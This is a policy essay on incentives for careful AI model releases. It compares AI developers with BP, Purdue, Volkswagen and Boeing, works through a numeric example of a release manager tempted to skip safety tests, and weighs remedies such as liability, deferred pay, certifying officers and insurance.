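In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided on the delay. Outsiders therefore don't know who proposed it or who argued against it, but a choice this large clearly involves the top of the company. At the Macondo well, a team leader could skip the cement survey on his own. AI companies presumably also make many decisions of that size, such as whether to spend another week on an odd test result.

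### Where AI companies resemble the four

Outsiders struggle to judge how much care an AI developer takes. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes choices about design, training and safety as "locked inside" a few companies. Even Anthropic's delay is hard to assess, because nobody outside the company can check whether the model would otherwise have been ready in November. Coffee pointed out in 1981 that safety violations often involve matters of judgement, which people can excuse to themselves without feeling that they are breaking the law. People who excuse their decisions this way won't worry about getting caught.

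Anthropic has begun to let outsiders review its internal data. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used that data to estimate that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, it is harder to measure how carefully a company develops its models than how fast it improves them.

Rivals also put pressure on AI developers' schedules, as Airbus did on Boeing's. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Competition has also affected written safety rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Axios' *AI labs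 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off slowing down together but each gains by racing ahead.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also make companies safer. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the four older companies faced no comparable pressure from job applicants.

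Knowledge is spread across an AI company much as it was at Boeing, where the chief project engineer said he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Penalties also arrive long after the choice. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a developer releases a major model every six months.

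| Choice | Time until the company's criminal settlement | Time until a court punished a person for it | Model releases before the company settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP: accept a failed pressure test, April 2010 | 2½ years | More than 5 years | 5 |
| Purdue: keep visiting suspect doctors, from May 2007 | Up to 13½ years | Nobody punished | Up to 27 |
| Volkswagen: develop the cheating software, 2006 | About 10 years | 11 years | About 20 |
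| Boeing: extend MCAS, March 2016 | Nearly 5 years | Nobody punished | 9 |

Purdue and Volkswagen hid what they were doing, which accounts for much of the delay before they were penalized. BP's well exploded within hours of the failed test, so if an AI model did visible damage soon after its release, its developer might be penalized about as quickly as BP was. But even that penalty would come five releases later, when the people responsible might be working for a rival.

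An accident can change a company's decisions much sooner than a penalty can. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its training. BP and Boeing also made some of their main changes soon after their accidents, before any court had penalized them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a $1 billion penalty reduced the company's value by the full amount, each of them would lose about $14 million, far more than any of BP's engineers had at stake.

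Polinsky and Shavell wrote in 1993 that even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, so no employee could pay for a major accident. Anthropic's seven founders are now an exception. Their holdings were together worth about $142 billion after the company's shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is more than twice what BP set aside for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, although a disaster at Anthropic would also reduce the value of the shares.

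These stakes may not make founders careful. A loss of $14 million is less than 0.1% of a $20 billion fortune. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and a founder who thinks of those shares as already gone might feel a loss of only $2.8 million. More importantly, an owner shares in the profits of a risky decision as well as the losses. Purdue's owners had far larger stakes in their company, yet according to the Justice Department they pressed for more sales while taking money out of it.

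The market's reaction to Anthropic's delay is mildly encouraging. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, which added about $3.5 billion to each founder's holding. Other news may have moved the price, but the delay evidently didn't frighten investors.

Most AI harms would also differ from Volkswagen's fraud. Volkswagen's engineers knew that the law forbade software that cheated on emissions tests, but no law specifies how many weeks of testing a model needs to be safe enough. A premature release would be more like the errors at Macondo or the design of MCAS, for which nobody went to prison. A company's own framework can provide a clearer rule, because a manager who skips a test the company has publicly promised can't easily call that decision a matter of judgement, though companies may respond by promising less.

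Written records could make it easier to prove what executives knew. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive each Risk Report along with staff comments on its weaknesses, so neither could plausibly claim not to know what it contains. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company can use these reports to signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such a report would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to want vaguer ones. This is the problem Arlen and Kraakman describe, where a company prefers not to look for wrongdoing.

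Finally, an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the company is worth, which is Coffee's deterrence trap. For the largest developers, this would take an extraordinary disaster. Anthropic is worth about $1.1 trillion, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, which is less than a thousandth of that. The trap matters more for smaller developers and for the worst outcomes. If a disaster destroyed the courts along with the company, no one could be penalized afterward, so only rules that apply before a release would help.

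### A release manager's choice

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the founder's 1.4% stake. A new model is ready except for six weeks of planned tests. The release manager gets a $200,000 bonus if she skips them and releases on time. Skipping them raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%. An accident would do $2 billion of harm, and the company would have to pay for all of it. Waiting would cost the company $20 million in profit.

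The tests prevent $40 million of harm on average (2% of $2 billion) and cost $20 million, so the company should wait. But the manager owns only 0.001% of its shares. If she releases now, she gains her bonus and $200, her share of the extra profit. Her share of the extra liability averages $400, so she releases. She would do the same if the company's liability were a hundred times larger.

A founder with 1.4% of the shares and the same bonus would gain $480,000 by releasing now but lose $560,000 on average, so he waits. This depends on the company expecting to pay for most of the harm. If its liability were below about $1.7 billion, he would release. The $80,000 difference is trivial to a billionaire, whose ambitions and beliefs about AI probably matter more.

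Now suppose the company holds back $1 million of the manager's pay for four years. If she loses it only after an accident, releasing now raises her chance of losing it by two percentage points. That costs her another $20,000 on average, which is far too little to change her mind. But if she loses the money whenever a later review finds that she skipped the tests, and the chance of that is 30%, releasing now costs her another $300,000 on average.

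| Who decides, and what they could lose | Gain from releasing now | Average loss from releasing now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with 0.001% of the shares | $200,200 | $400 | Release |
| Founder with 1.4% of the shares | $480,000 | $560,000 | Wait |
| Manager who also loses $1 million after an accident | $200,200 | $20,400 | Release |
| Manager who also loses $1 million if a review finds missing tests | $200,200 | $300,400 | Wait |

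The company would have to hold back about $10 million to make her wait if it penalized only accidents. It would have to hold back only about $670,000 if it penalized skipped tests, because a review is much more likely to find a missing test than the model is to cause an accident. The result holds even if she is somewhat impatient. If she values a dollar in four years at 80 cents today, the held-back pay still costs her $240,000 on average.

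### What each remedy would fix

Much of the debate about AI liability concerns how much the company should pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to make developers more liable. He told Munis that the liability shield OpenAI backed in Illinois was "pretty indefensible", because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

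In the example, a shield that reduced the company's liability to zero would lead even the founder to release. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers liable even if they weren't careless, partly because victims can't see the evidence they would need to prove carelessness. The bill would give the company and the founder good reason to wait, but it would barely change the manager's choice, so it needs a second measure that applies to her.

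Deferred pay can do this, and it also shortens the wait for a penalty, since the tests can be reviewed before any accident or court ruling. The sums would have to be large. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI offered its head of preparedness, whose work feeds into release decisions, a base salary of $550,000 plus shares. Holding back $670,000 from someone on that salary would mean holding back shares too. Someone other than the manager must also choose the tests, because the manager could protect her pay by choosing easy ones. If only one company deferred pay, it might lose staff to rivals that pay at once.

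**A named officer** who certifies the tests would address the problem of scattered knowledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would suit the role, but signing off a report under company policy is different from signing a certificate with legal penalties for false statements. The certificate should cover facts, such as which tests the company ran, what they found and which planned tests it left out, because a false statement about these is much easier to prove than poor judgement about whether a model is safe. Boeing's chief project engineer could not honestly have signed such a certificate for MCAS without finding out that it relied on a single sensor.

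One weakness is that Anthropic's officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so the officer could relax the requirements before certifying that the company had met them. Outside reviewers would make this harder. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

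**Limits on indemnification** would stop the company from paying a penalty meant for an individual. They would do little under the main AI statutes, which don't penalize executives, but could matter if a state won a case like Florida's against Altman. Polinsky and Shavell would let employees buy insurance or accept the company's protection as long as the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. The case for limits is therefore strongest where the law caps the company's liability or a disaster would bankrupt it. Germany requires executives to bear part of an insured loss, but the cap on their share can be as low as one and a half years' salary. The rule would need changing for AI founders, because that amount means little to someone with $20 billion in shares.

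**Insurance** for the company's own liability can help with disasters whose losses exceed the company's assets, and an insurer that inspects its customers can see safety efforts that outsiders can't. But insurance can also make a company careless. In the example, if the premium were the same with or without the tests, the company would have a financial reason to wait only if it still bore more than half of the loss. An insurer could safely cover more if it checked the tests and charged extra when they were missing. Insurers of directors and officers generally haven't monitored companies this way, and Anthropic has warned that the largest AI losses may be beyond what insurers can cover.

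None of these remedies removes the pressure from rivals. A manager with deferred pay and an officer with a certificate to sign may both want to wait, but their company still falls behind if its competitors don't. In September 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc slowdowns, as Fortune (2026) reported. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can advance. The five main principles in his outline don't include personal penalties. Common rules and personal penalties would work well together, because the rules would keep careful companies from falling behind and the penalties would give people inside each company a reason to follow the rules.
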